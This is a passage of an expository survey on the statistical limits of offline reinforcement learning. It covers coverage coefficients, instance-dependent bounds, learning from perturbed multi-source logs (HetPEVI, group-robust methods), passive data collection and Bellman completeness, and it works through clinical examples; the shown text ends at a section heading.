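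The second term comes from an instance with perfect expert data. Many states each appear in a given record with probability 1/(N + 1), so each has about a 37% chance of being absent from all N records. A learner that reaches an absent state has to guess, and a wrong guess sends it to a state where it earns no reward for the rest of the episode. This can happen at any of about 1/(1 − γ) steps and lose up to 1/(1 − γ) in reward, so the term contains the square of 1/(1 − γ).

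### What the bound implies for a particular log

In these theorems, each problem consists of an environment and a data distribution, and the worst case is taken over both, so the behaviour policy is part of the hard instance. The proof uses a behaviour policy that pulls the rare arm as seldom as C* allows, and pairs it with rewards that make the missing data matter. The theorem guarantees that at least one such combination exists for each C* and N. It doesn't imply that other behaviour policies would cause the same difficulty, because that would require a proof that holds for every behaviour policy.

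A log with C* = 100 can still be useful. Suppose the clinic from the earlier examples has records of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom took the antibiotic at the first visit. The painkiller would be at least as good a first choice only if the antibiotic's recovery rate were 43% or less instead of 80%. The divergence between a log from this clinic and one from a clinic with a 43% rate is about 28, so the two-environment bound on the error is less than one in a trillion. The bandit above had the same C* and number of records, but its learner had to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

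Analysts can apply the method to their own data without knowing C*. They use the recorded counts to look for a plausible environment that would reverse the recommendation while making the log almost as likely. If one exists, no algorithm can justify the recommendation from that log alone. When the log combines several perturbed sources, or an adversary may have altered some records, the search must cover more environments because more are compatible with the data.

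### Bounds that depend on the problem

A worst-case bound gives the same answer for every problem with the same S, C* and horizon. Instance-dependent bounds use more detail about the environment and the log. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, analysed a pessimistic method for problems with a fixed horizon H and a log of n episodes. Up to logarithmic factors, the main part of its gap is at most a constant times the sum, over all steps and all state-action pairs that the best policy visits, of

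(occupancy under the best policy) × √(variance / (n × frequency in the data)).

The variance is of the reward plus the best policy's value in the next state. A rarely recorded state-action pair adds little to the sum if its consequences are predictable or if the best policy seldom visits it, whereas C* depends only on the worst ratio.

In the clinic example, suppose the rewards themselves never vary and the log covers a million patients, with 1% on the antibiotic at the first visit. The only uncertain outcome that matters is whether a patient recovers on the antibiotic. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sum is 0.0024, and a secondary term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n adds 0.0008. The worst-case formula √(H³SC*/n) gives 0.04, more than ten times their total.

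Yin and Wang's result also implies this worst-case formula, which has the best possible dependence on the horizon. Their method achieves that dependence with a penalty based on the estimated variance. Rashidinejad and colleagues had expected this kind of refinement to work.

If nothing in the environment is random, the main sum is zero and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Yin and Wang acknowledge that even this rate may be far from optimal, because the learner could then learn everything about a state-action pair from a single record of it. If the log lacks pairs that the best policy needs, their bound includes a constant that no amount of data removes. This constant is the sum, over the steps, of the probability that the best policy has already left the recorded pairs.

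A lower bound for one fixed environment is harder to formulate, because a "learner" that ignores the data and always outputs that environment's best policy has no gap there. Yin and Wang therefore compare each environment with whichever nearby environment makes it hardest for a learner to do well in both. They take the given transition probabilities, shift a small amount of probability, of order 1/√n, towards next states with above-average value, and show that no learner does well in both environments once n is large enough.

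The lower bound has the same form as the sum above but is smaller by a factor of √(H/m), where m is the frequency of the rarest pair in the data. Yin and Wang attribute this factor to technical reasons and call their upper bound nearly optimal. In the clinic, with H = 2 and m = 0.01, the factor is about 14, so the evidence for optimality on individual problems is weaker than "nearly optimal" suggests.

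### Problems with a clear best action

The worst-case construction also relies on making the two arms more alike as the log gets longer. In a real problem, the difference between two drugs stays the same as records accumulate. If Δ is fixed, the two-environment bound on the expected gap is (Δ/4)exp(−8Δ²N/C*), which falls exponentially with N.

Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in linear models with many steps in *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They assume that the best action in each state is better than every worse action by at least a fixed margin. With K recorded episodes, their method's gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/(margin × K), up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/√K in the worst case. Halving the gap therefore takes about twice as much data instead of four times as much. The log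 only needs to cover one optimal policy, and the behaviour policy may have changed in response to earlier episodes, as an online learner's does. They also assume that the learner knows which actions the behaviour policy could have taken in each state.

They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on K and the margin, for coverage coefficients of at least 2. But the upper bound grows with the cube of a coefficient κ, which is one divided by the frequency of the rarest pair in the data, while the lower bound grows only linearly with the coverage coefficient. If both coefficients are 100, this difference alone adds a factor of 10,000 to the gap between the bounds. The lower bound shows that some problem with a positive margin is this hard, so faster learning may be possible on others.

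The gap can reach exactly zero under stronger conditions. If each best action is unique, and the features of the best actions in states the best policy reaches also account for the features of the best actions in states the behaviour policy reaches, then the method finds the best policy with high probability after a finite number of episodes. That number can be very large because its formula includes the product of the coefficients κ over all steps, which is ten billion for ten steps with a κ of 10 each.

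### Learning about actions that the log lacks

The two-environment proof for missing data needs a second environment that differs from the first only in actions missing from the log. If the learner can rule out that environment, the proof fails. Many analyses assume realizability, which means that the true value function lies in the class of functions the learner searches. Under this assumption, a small enough class can rule out the second environment.

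Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, built a measure of data quality on this idea. For a single decision, let f* be the true reward function and f any other function in the class. They look for an exponent ρ and a constant B such that, for every f,

(average of f* − f under the target policy)^(2ρ) ≤ B × (average of (f* − f)² in the data).

If this holds, any function that fits the log well must also predict the target policy's average reward well, even if the log doesn't contain that policy's actions. When ρ = 1, B is never larger than the usual coverage coefficient and can be much smaller.

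In one of their examples, the behaviour policy and the target policy share no actions. Actions are points in space, and the reward is 1 on one side of an unknown plane through the origin and 0 on the other. The log contains points at one distance from the origin, and the target policy picks random points at another distance. The coverage coefficient is infinite, yet the learner needs no data to evaluate the target policy, because half of its points lie on each side of the plane, wherever the plane is. This example is easy because the policies being compared all have the same value. But the log would also help a learner choose a single good point at the new distance, because points in the same direction from the origin lie on the same side of the plane.

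Another example is like a drug that works at any dose above an unknown threshold. Suppose the log contains few doses just above the threshold, with the chance of a recorded dose within t of it proportional to t⁴, while the target policy spreads its doses evenly. The coverage coefficient is again infinite. Estimating the threshold too high by t changes the target policy's predicted value in proportion to t, but conflicts with a share of the records proportional to only t⁴. The definition gives ρ = 2. Learning is possible but slow, since halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

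For ρ of at least 1 and a large enough log, Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that every learner has an expected gap of at least a constant times (Bd/n)^(1/(2ρ)) on some problem, where d measures how flexible the function class is. One of their methods matches this bound up to logarithmic factors and a dependence on the number of actions. With several steps, the upper and lower bounds also differ by a factor of H. These are still worst-case results, because the theorist chooses the function class and the behaviour policy along with the environment. Like C*, ρ and B depend on the true reward function, so an analyst cannot compute them from the log.

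## Good and bad behaviour policies across perturbed data sources

The lower bounds so far assume that the log comes from the environment in which the learned policy will be used. Often it comes from several other environments instead. For example, a health authority may want one treatment guideline for a whole country but have records only from individual hospitals, whose patients respond somewhat differently. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Data Sources* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) proves that a learner needs a minimum number of sources as well as a minimum number of records. More records from each source cannot make up for having too few sources.

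### Sources that equal the target on average

In this model, the learner has data from L sources but none from the target environment. The sources share the target's states, actions and horizon H, but have different rewards and transition probabilities. For each source and step, these are drawn independently from an unknown distribution whose mean is the target's rewards and transition probabilities. Each source has its own behaviour policy and contributes K trajectories, or recorded episodes. The learner knows which source each trajectory came from, but not the behaviour policies or the size of the perturbations.

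Suppose 80% of patients in the target clinic recover after starting the antibiotic, and the rates in three source clinics are 95%, 70% and 75%. Ten million records from the second clinic would determine its 70% rate very precisely, but they would still provide only one noisy estimate of the target clinic's 80%.

Two quantities describe how useful the sources are. For each state-action pair that the best policy visits at a given step, count the sources whose behaviour policies can reach that pair. The number of useful sources, L†, is the smallest of these counts. The collective coverage C† then compares frequencies, much as C* does for a single log:

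C† is the largest average ratio for any of these pairs. The ratio is the pair's occupancy under the best policy, capped at 1/S, divided by the pair's frequency in one source's data, and the average is over the sources that reach the pair.

Here S is the number of states. With one unperturbed source and without the cap of 1/S, C† would equal C*.

For example, suppose 10 of 30 source clinics always prescribe the antibiotic and the other 20 always prescribe the painkiller. The best policy in the target is to prescribe the antibiotic first and then the painkiller. Only the 10 antibiotic clinics have records of the antibiotic at the first visit, so L† is 10. If 10% of patients at each painkiller clinic come back recovering, C† is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each clinic alone has an infinite C*, but C† is finite because the clinics together cover both halves of the best policy.

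### The two requirements

The lower bound applies to any L†, C† and S, with H at least 4, C† at least 4/S and ε a small enough fraction of H. A learner needs both

L†K ≥ c₁C†H²S/ε² and L† ≥ c₂H²/ε²,

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. If either condition fails, there are two possible targets, with matching sources and behaviour policies, such that every learner has a suboptimality gap above ε with probability at least 1/8 in one of them.

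The condition on L†K concerns the total number of trajectories from useful sources and resembles the bounds for a single log. The condition on L† alone concerns source diversity, and Shi and colleagues believe it was new to offline reinforcement learning. This second condition comes from the perturbations, not from dividing the data among sources. In *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), M agents with different behaviour policies act in one shared environment. Their combined data only have to cover the best policy, and the number of records needed is of order H⁷SC*/(Mε²), with C* averaged over the agents. More agents reduce this number, but the bound sets no minimum for M that depends on ε.

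### Two sources and two targets

The proof starts from two possible targets, A and B, as in the two-environment method, but the learner sees only sources, not the target. If the target is A, each source is of type A with probability 1 − α and of type B with probability α. If the target is B, these probabilities are swapped.

All four environments have the same layout. One state pays 1 at every step and the others pay nothing. The learned policy starts in the paying state and makes one decision that matters, at the first step, between actions 0, 1 and 2. The action determines the probability of staying in the paying state, and after that the state never changes. For H = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formulas in the proof give α = 0.484 and these probabilities of staying:

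| Environment | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.8650 | 0.7400 | 0.8005 |
| Source B | 0.7400 | 0.8650 | 0.8005 |
| Target A | 0.8045 | 0.8005 | 0.8005 |
| Target B | 0.8005 | 0.8045 | 0.8005 |

Target A is a weighted average of the two sources, with weights 0.516 and 0.484. Within each source, actions 0 and 1 differ by 0.125, which is easy to detect. These differences have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so the actions differ by only 0.004 in the target. Over the remaining 99 steps, this difference adds up to about 0.4, four times the permitted gap.

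Shi and colleagues then assign each source a good or a bad behaviour policy. The good policy takes actions 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the bad policy always takes action 2. L† of the sources have the good policy, and the rest have the bad one.

Action 2 leads to the same outcomes in source A and source B, so a log from a bad source has the same distribution whichever target is the true one. Only the L† good sources therefore contribute to the total KL divergence, and adding any number of bad sources would not change it.

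The misleading evidence comes from sources with the good behaviour policy. If the target is A, 48.4% of those sources are of type B, where a well-run comparison with unlimited data shows that action 1 is better. "Good" describes only which actions the policy tries, so data from a source with a good policy can still point to the wrong action for the target. The bad sources contain no evidence favouring either action 0 or action 1. The perturbations are random, so the theorem does not cover an adversary who deliberately alters the records.

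### Where the two requirements come from

To see why the number of sources matters, suppose that someone tells the learner the type of every good source, which is the most it could learn from unlimited trajectories. Extra information cannot make the targets harder to tell apart, so the divergence with this information is at least as large as the real one. The problem is now like tossing a coin once per source, where heads has a probability of 51.6% in target A and 48.4% in target B. Each toss adds a divergence of

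(1 − 2α) log((1 − α)/α), or about 0.002,

and K does not appear in this formula.

By the two-environment bound, the probability of error is at least 1/8 while the total divergence is no more than log 2. Shi and colleagues round the divergence up and find that this holds whenever

L† ≤ H² log 2/(4096ε²),

which is about 169 in the example. With 169 good sources, every learner has a gap above 0.1 at least an eighth of the time in one of the targets, even if each source supplies a billion trajectories.

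This example is actually harder than that. When the types are known, the best rule is a majority vote, which is wrong about 34% of the time with 169 sources. Reducing its error to one in eight takes about 1,300 sources.

These numbers depend heavily on the accuracy required. A gap of 0.1 is a thousandth of the largest possible return, 100. For a gap of 1, the formula rules out only one source, and a majority vote would need 13. The numbers also depend on how much the sources differ. If actions 0 and 1 differed by 0.0125 within each source instead of 0.125, the same argument would rule out only about a hundredth as many sources.

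For the condition on the number of trajectories, the proof uses the same layout but sets α to 1/4 and makes the two actions differ by only 8ε/H = 0.008 within each source. Three-quarters of the sources favour the right action, so a vote among five fully known sources would be right 90% of the time. But the learner has to detect the difference of 0.008 from the trajectories. The proof bounds the divergence by comparing a type A source under one target with a type B source under the other, as if every source changed type when the target did. The total divergence is therefore at most L†K times that of a single trajectory.

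Only trajectories that start in the rewarding state contribute, and C†S reflects how rare they are. If 1% of the trajectories in the data start there, the proof shows that about 68,000 trajectories from good sources are too few, whether they come from 100 sources or 10,000.

Both bounds hold in every version of the construction, so the divergence is at most the smaller of the two. The theorist chooses α and the difference between actions to make one bound small.

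### HetPEVI and its two-part penalty

Shi and colleagues also give a method, HetPEVI, which adapts pessimistic value iteration to several sources. For each state-action pair and step, it estimates the reward and transition probabilities separately in every source that recorded the pair, and averages these estimates with equal weight. The rest works as it does for a single log, except that the penalty on each Q-value has two parts:

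sample part = cH √(log(SAH/δ) × (sum of 1/nₗ)) / m

source part = cH √(log(SAH/δ) / m).

Here m is the number of sources that recorded the pair, nₗ is the number of times source l recorded it, A is the number of actions, δ is the permitted probability of error and c is a constant. The sample part accounts for not knowing each source exactly, and the source part accounts for how far the average of m sources may be from the target.

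If every source has n records of the pair, the sample part is smaller than the source part by a factor of √n. With 100 records each, it is a tenth as large. Another 10,000 records from the same sources would barely change the total penalty, but quadrupling the number of sources would halve it.

When all sources are weighted equally, adding a very small one can increase the penalty. Suppose nine sources have 10,000 records each. Ignoring the factors common to both parts of the penalty, the total is 0.003 + 0.333 = 0.337 after rounding. If a tenth source contributes a single record, the total rises to 0.100 + 0.316 = 0.416, so the learner would do better to discard that source. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that sources with poor coverage may not help their method, and suggest giving uncertain sources less weight.

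The source part has to allow for any possible perturbation. An analyst who knows that the perturbations are small can reduce this part in proportion to their typical size. It disappears if the target is a known weighted average of the sources, because the relationship between the sources and the target is then not random.

### How close the guarantee comes to the lower bound

Up to logarithmic factors, HetPEVI's gap is of order

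√(C†H⁴S/(L†K)) + √(H⁴/L†),

provided that K is large enough for each useful source to record the pairs it can reach. The dependence on L†, C†, K, S and ε matches the lower bound, but H⁴ takes the place of H².

Shi and colleagues describe the method as optimal up to a factor polynomial in the horizon H, which is 10,000 for H = 100. Ignoring constants, the upper bound's second term is smaller than the largest possible gap, H, only if L† exceeds H², also 10,000. The upper bound therefore guarantees nothing with 9,000 sources, far more than the 169 with which the lower bound rules out a gap of 0.1.

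Part of the distance between the upper and lower bounds arises because the lower bound is too weak. A log without perturbations is a special case of this problem, and in Yin and Wang's analysis the best possible gap for that case is of order √(H³SC*/n) for n episodes. The number of trajectories must therefore grow at least as fast as H³. The correct power of H for the number of sources could be anywhere from 2 to 4.

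The experiments use a small target problem with two states, 20 actions and 20 steps. One action in one state gives a reward of 0.9, and every other state-action pair gives 0.1. In each source, the reward for a given state, action and step is randomly set to 0 or 1, with a mean equal to the target's reward. HetPEVI consistently did better than a baseline that learned a separate policy from each source and picked at random among their actions. With enough sources and trajectories, HetPEVI came close to the best possible return.

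This baseline is easy to beat because a policy learned from one source can prefer the wrong action. At any step in any source, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 19 inferior actions gives a reward of 1. Every source had the same behaviour policy, which took the best action 20% of the time. The experiments therefore did not test a mixture of good and bad behaviour policies, or sources that each cover only part of the best policy.

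### When the perturbations do not average out

HetPEVI's guarantee depends on the data sources matching the target task on average. Shi and colleagues give the example of learning to pick up a bowl from records of four other bowls, one larger, one smaller, one heavier and one lighter. They argue that if the shapes and weights average out to those of the target bowl, the dynamics should conceivably average out too. This requires the outcome to change roughly in proportion to shape and weight. If a robot's gripper drops anything above 350 grams, for example, source bowls of 200 and 400 grams have the same average weight as a 300-gram target bowl, but half of the source lifts fail while the target bowl never falls.

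A bias that all sources share is more dangerous, because the source part of the penalty shrinks as more biased sources are added. If resistant bacteria are common in all the source clinics but not in the target, the learner prescribes the painkiller with growing confidence as more clinics contribute.

The proof also treats the sources that recorded an action as a random sample of all sources. This assumption fails if doctors respond to their own results. Suppose the recovery rate on the antibiotic is 70% in half of the clinics and 10% in the other half. The mean is 40%, just below the 43% at which the two drugs are equally good first choices, so the painkiller is slightly better for the target. If doctors in the low-recovery clinics have given up the antibiotic, every record of it comes from the high-recovery clinics. HetPEVI then estimates a 70% recovery rate and prescribes the antibiotic,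 no matter how many clinics take part. The lower-bound construction, by contrast, assigns the bad policy to sources independently of their type.

### Records without source labels

HetPEVI also needs a label showing which source each record came from. In the clinic example, antibiotic patients recover at rates of 70% and 10%, and the learner can use the labels to average the two rates and get 40%. If doctors give the antibiotic to 90% of patients at the first clinic and 10% at the second, a learner without labels calculates that 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10% = 64% of all antibiotic patients recovered, which makes the antibiotic look clearly better.

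*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds in general. Without environment labels, records from several environments are indistinguishable from records from one average environment, in which each source's weight for an action depends on how often its behaviour policy took that action. In the paper's example, the best policy for this average environment earns 0 across the real environments, although 0.5 is possible. Labels alone would not prevent this, because the data contain no records of the chosen actions from the environments where they fail.

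The methods of Wang and colleagues use the labels to make a separate pessimistic estimate for each environment. One method needs on the order of H² log A/ε² environments, which has the same dependence on H and ε as the lower bound of Shi and colleagues. Unlike Shi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues look for the policy with the highest average return across environments, which need not be the best policy for the mean environment. If a treatment always works in half of the hospitals and never works in the rest, the average probability of two successes in a row is 1/2, but in the mean environment it is 1/4. Shi and colleagues avoid this difference by assuming that the perturbations at different steps are independent. That assumption is hard to defend for hospitals, since bacteria that resist a drug at the first visit will probably resist it at the second.

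The two approaches also treat uninformative sources differently. HetPEVI leaves out a source that never recorded an action. In the bound of Wang and colleagues, each environment whose data does not cover the best policy adds to the error.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Domain-Unlabeled Data* (2024) studies logs in which most records lack a label for their environment. It separates this problem from that of not knowing how good the behaviour policy was, and the latter had received more attention. Shi and colleagues suggest grouping unlabelled records by likely source before applying their method, but say that guarantees for this step are hard to obtain.

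### Planning for the worst source

A learner need not assume anything about the mean if it aims to do well in every source. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) take this approach for linear models in *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*. For each feature, their method estimates the value in every source, keeps the lowest estimate and subtracts a penalty based on the most uncertain source. This protects against every source and against environments that combine the worst features of several.

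Up to logarithmic factors, the gap is of order d²H²/√N, where d is the number of features and N is the number of trajectories in the smallest source. The guarantee requires no minimum number of sources, because the sources now define the goal. For the same reason, it does not extend to a new hospital unless that hospital resembles some mixture of the old ones.

This goal changes which behaviour policies are useful. In the construction with targets A and B, the lowest probability of staying in the rewarding state is 0.74 for actions 0 and 1, but 0.8005 for action 2. A learner that plans for the worst source should therefore choose action 2, which the bad behaviour policy always takes. Sources with missing actions can now do harm, because the guarantee requires every source to cover the robust policy and can fail if even one source lacks the necessary records.

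Rare actions also cause errors here. In one simulation, Xu and colleagues gave each of four sources only ten records of an action that was good in three sources and poor in the fourth. Without a penalty, the learner sometimes overestimated the action in the fourth source, and its error stopped falling even as records of the other actions increased. With a large enough penalty, the error kept falling at close to the predicted rate.

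They also applied the method to the records of 5,700 patients with multiple sclerosis. The options at each of four stages, six months apart, were no disease-modifying drug, a standard one or a high-efficacy one. The data sources were younger patients in the Mass General Brigham hospital network, older patients in the same network, and patients in the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center network. The table shows the estimated change in return compared with the care patients actually received, averaged over 50 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

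| Method | Younger, Mass General Brigham | Older, Mass General Brigham | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all records | −3.1% | −3.3% | −3.4% |
| Learn a policy per source, choose among them at random | +0.4% | +0.8% | +3.1% |
| Average the sources' value estimates | −1.1% | +2.7% | +3.1% |
| Plan for the worst source | +3.0% | +2.0% | +3.8% |

Pooling the sources did worse than the doctors in all three groups, while the methods that kept the sources apart mostly did better. This supports keeping the source labels, but the evidence is modest. The figures are estimates from old records, not results from treated patients, and they varied by several percentage points between divisions. Two of the three sources are also age groups within one network, so the comparison provides little evidence about differences between hospitals.

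Because the smallest source limits the guarantee, Xu and colleagues also analyse pooling similar sources into groups, which the analyst has to choose in advance. The guarantee then depends on the size of the smallest group instead of the smallest source, but it includes an added error that grows with the differences inside each group. For single decisions, Carranza and Athey's *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources* (2024) takes a related approach and minimises the largest regret over a family of possible target populations.

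### Adding data from the target

A modest amount of target data can replace many sources. In the construction with a difference of 0.004, about 52,000 target episodes, split equally between actions 0 and 1, would reduce the error to one in eight. The same accuracy takes 1,300 perturbed sources, each known perfectly.

The learner then has to decide how much weight to give the source data. *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples* (2024) combined 1,000 records from the target levels of video games with 40,000 from other levels, and compared seven ways of weighting the two datasets in five games. Its error bound depends on the variance and on the difference between the two environments' dynamics. The paper acknowledges that both are hard to estimate, because a precise estimate would require full access to both environments. *Direct Knowledge Transfer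 for Offline Q-Learning* (2026) extends the setting to several sources, which may differ from the target in rewards, transitions and starting states.

Other work lets the learner act in the target environment after studying the logged data. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a minimax lower bound for this case, which limits how much a source with different dynamics can reduce the need for new experience. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) aims to measure separately how much difficulty comes from the difference between environments and how much from the behaviour policy's coverage.

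*A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) combines both faults in one hard instance. The source matches the target except at the best actions, where it shrinks the parameter that distinguishes them, reducing it to zero if the permitted shift is large enough. The behaviour policy also rarely takes the "gateway" action that leads to the states where these choices arise, so N source records count as only about N/C* in the bound. Unlike the bad policy of Shi and colleagues, this one occasionally takes the best actions, but in an environment that understates their value.

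## Limits that remain when the behaviour policy is sensible

In the lower bounds for a single log, the theorist chooses both the behaviour policy and the environment, and can pick a policy that rarely takes the action that matters. Nobody planning to collect data would choose such a policy. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the data collector chooses the behaviour policy first, and the theorist then chooses the environment. The collector knows the states and actions but nothing about the rewards or transitions, and cannot change the policy as results come in. A hospital is in this position if it has to get a protocol approved before it treats the first patient.

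Even the best such policy needs, on some problem, a number of episodes of order

A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²,

where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With four actions, ten steps and at least 11 states, the leading factor is 4¹⁰, or about one million.

### A chain of correct actions

The hard environment is a chain of H states plus a dead end. In each state of the chain, one action leads to the next state and all the others lead to the dead end. The only reward comes from taking one particular action in the last state of the chain. This reward is random, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 2ε or −2ε. The best policy follows the chain to collect the reward if the mean is positive and avoids the reward if the mean is negative. Any policy the learner chooses has a suboptimality gap of at least ε in at least one of the two cases.

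The theorist knows the behaviour policy, so the correct action in each state can be the one that this policy takes least often. With A actions, its probability is at most 1/A, and an episode collects the final reward with probability at most 1/Aᴴ. Only these episodes help to tell the two environments apart, and each adds 8ε² to the KL divergence. By the two-environment argument, a learner that wants an error probability below δ needs more than

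Aᴴ log(1/(4δ)) / (8ε²)

episodes. For A = 4, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 21 million, of which only about 20 reach the reward if the behaviour policy is uniformly random.

In this environment, an online learner could retrace the part of the chain it has already learned and try one new action at a time, so it would need at most 40 episodes to find the reward and about 70 more to determine its sign.

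The uniformly random policy is the collector's best choice because it makes the least common action as common as possible. A policy that in every state takes one action 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time raises the factor from 4¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. The result means that a collector who knows nothing about the environment cannot guarantee coverage with a C* below Aᴴ when there are enough states for the chain.

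The exponent also depends on S because the number of states limits the length of the chain. If either the horizon or the number of states is small, learning remains feasible. Xiao and colleagues show this with a simple method that estimates the transition probabilities from data logged by a uniformly random policy, then plans as if the estimates were exact. The amount of data it needs is of order S³A^(min(H, S) + 2)/ε², multiplied by a power of the effective horizon.

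This upper bound is proven only when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. For longer horizons, the proof treats the uniformly random policy as a random choice among all fixed policies, which is wrong if an episode can return to the same state. Suppose one action keeps the learner in the same state and the others lead to a dead end. The random policy stays for 20 steps in a row with probability A⁻²⁰, but because there are only two states, the proof assumes a probability of at least A⁻².

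The number of records needed is exponential because the collector must reach each state by following a policy. With a simulator that can start in any state, the collector could begin at the end of the chain, and the number of records needed would grow only in proportion to SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). For the long-run average reward, by contrast, no finite number of episodes is enough, because the theorist can make an important state arbitrarily slow to reach without reducing its effect on the average.

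### Starting from a nearly optimal policy

Xiao and colleagues prove that a learner may need exponentially many episodes to get within ε of the best return, even if the behaviour policy that gathered the data is already within 2ε of it.

We can see why in the same chain, where the best return is only 2ε. A behaviour policy that almost never reaches the reward is therefore already within 2ε of that return.

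A learner can match the behaviour policy's gap of 2ε without any analysis by copying that policy, and the exponential lower bound applies only to halving the gap. The bound also does not rule out learning from a good policy's log when C* is small.

### Exact answers at points chosen in advance

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2021) shows that limits on offline learning remain even when a linear model lets the learner generalise from recorded state-action pairs to unrecorded ones, and even when the data are far more informative. The collector chooses in advance a list of state-action pairs, or a list of policies to run. For every pair that is listed or that the policies can reach, the learner receives the exact reward and transition probabilities, as if it had infinitely many records. It also knows d features whose weighted sum gives the optimal Q-function.

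In discounted problems with an infinite horizon, the list of queries must still grow exponentially with the number of features d, roughly as (1/(1 − γ))ᵈ. Xiao and colleagues give the exponent in one version of the theorem as (d − 1)/2. With γ = 0.99 and 11 features, that version requires on the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, queries.

The difficulty comes from bootstrapping. A query does not reveal the value of a pair, only an equation that links it to the value of the next one. If φ and φ⁺ are the feature vectors of the two pairs and θ is the unknown weight vector, the equation is

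(φ − γφ⁺) · θ = r.

Suppose there is one feature, equal to 0.495 at the current state-action pair and 0.5 at the next, with γ = 0.99 and no reward. The Bellman equation becomes 0.495θ = 0.99 × 0.5θ, which holds for every θ, so it doesn't determine the pair's value even though the learner knows the reward and transition exactly.

Zanette constructs environments in which the informative queries lie in a tiny region of the feature space whose location varies between environments. A list of queries chosen in advance will miss the region in some environment unless the list is exponentially long. An online learner can use earlier answers to locate the region. The problem also disappears with a fixed horizon H, because the value at the last step is the reward. The learner can work backwards from there and needs only dH exact queries.

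The two results therefore identify different difficulties. Zanette's bound needs a large state space, because in a small one, a single exact query for each state-action pair would reveal the whole environment. The chain needs only a few states, but its learner gets noisy episodes from a policy. Exact answers are unrealistic, as Xiao and colleagues point out, but Zanette's lower bound still applies to a learner with ordinary records of the same pairs, because those records contain less information.

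### Bellman completeness

When the data do cover what the learner needs, a moderate C* is enough for learning in a small state space. In a large one, such as the space of all possible medical scans, most states appear in the log at most once, so the learner has to rely on a function class to generalise. A useful guarantee would require a number of records that depends on the coverage, the horizon, the accuracy and the logarithm of the size of the function class, but not on the number of states.

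Realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true value function, is the obvious requirement for the class. Many guarantees also assume Bellman completeness, which concerns the Bellman update of a function f:

(Tf)(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average, over next states s′, of the largest f(s′, a′).

A function class is Bellman complete if the Bellman update of every function in the class is also in the class. Some papers instead let the updates belong to a second class that the learner also knows.

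Completeness matters because a standard method, fitted Q-iteration, repeatedly fits a new function to the update of the previous one. If the update lies outside the class, the fit has an error that more data cannot remove, and that error carries into later rounds. Completeness is also harder to arrange than realizability, because adding a function to a class never breaks realizability but can break completeness if that function's update is not in the class.

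### Full coverage with realizability is not enough

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) settled a 2019 conjecture by proving that a learner cannot in general do without a condition of this kind. In its construction, the data cover every state-action pair that any policy can reach, with a ratio of at most 16. The class has only two functions and contains the value function of every policy, not just the best one. The number of records needed still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large.

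The learner makes one decision that matters. A safe action leads to a state that pays 3/8 at every step, leaving aside a small adjustment for discounting. A risky action leads to one of a large number of intermediate states, which the paper calls "planted". A planted state leads either to a state that pays 1 or to one that pays 0. Other intermediate states are "unplanted". No policy can reach them, but they appear in the log anyway. They lead either to a state Z or to the state that pays 0, and the log has no record of what Z pays. The environment belongs to one of two families:

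| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to the state paying 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Payment in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of the risky action | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The safe action is better in family 1 and the risky one in family 2. But in both families, 1/8 of the recorded transitions from intermediate states lead to the state with reward 1, 3/8 lead to Z and 1/2 lead to the state with reward 0, so these totals can't be used to tell which action is better.

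A learner that knew which states were planted could check where they lead, but the log contains only separate transitions. One record may show the risky action leading to a state, and another may show where an intermediate state leads, but the learner can connect them only if both involve the same state. With enough states, this almost never happens. The function class does not help either, because within each family all intermediate states have the same value, planted or not.

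Extra data causes the harm here, a problem Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. Without the unplanted states in the log, the learner could estimate the risky action's value from a few records.

A log produced entirely by running policies cannot contain unreachable states. Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for data from a mixture of policies, using several nested layers of planted and unplanted states. Every state in this construction is reachable, but the chance of reaching Z shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The number of records needed is at least of the order of the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)), where C is the limit on the coverage ratio.

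The class in the first construction is not Bellman complete. Updating family 1's value function with family 2's transitions gives planted states a value of 1/2 and unplanted states a value of 1/6, again ignoring discounting. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of planted states, and the number of such sets is exponential in S.

### Whole trajectories

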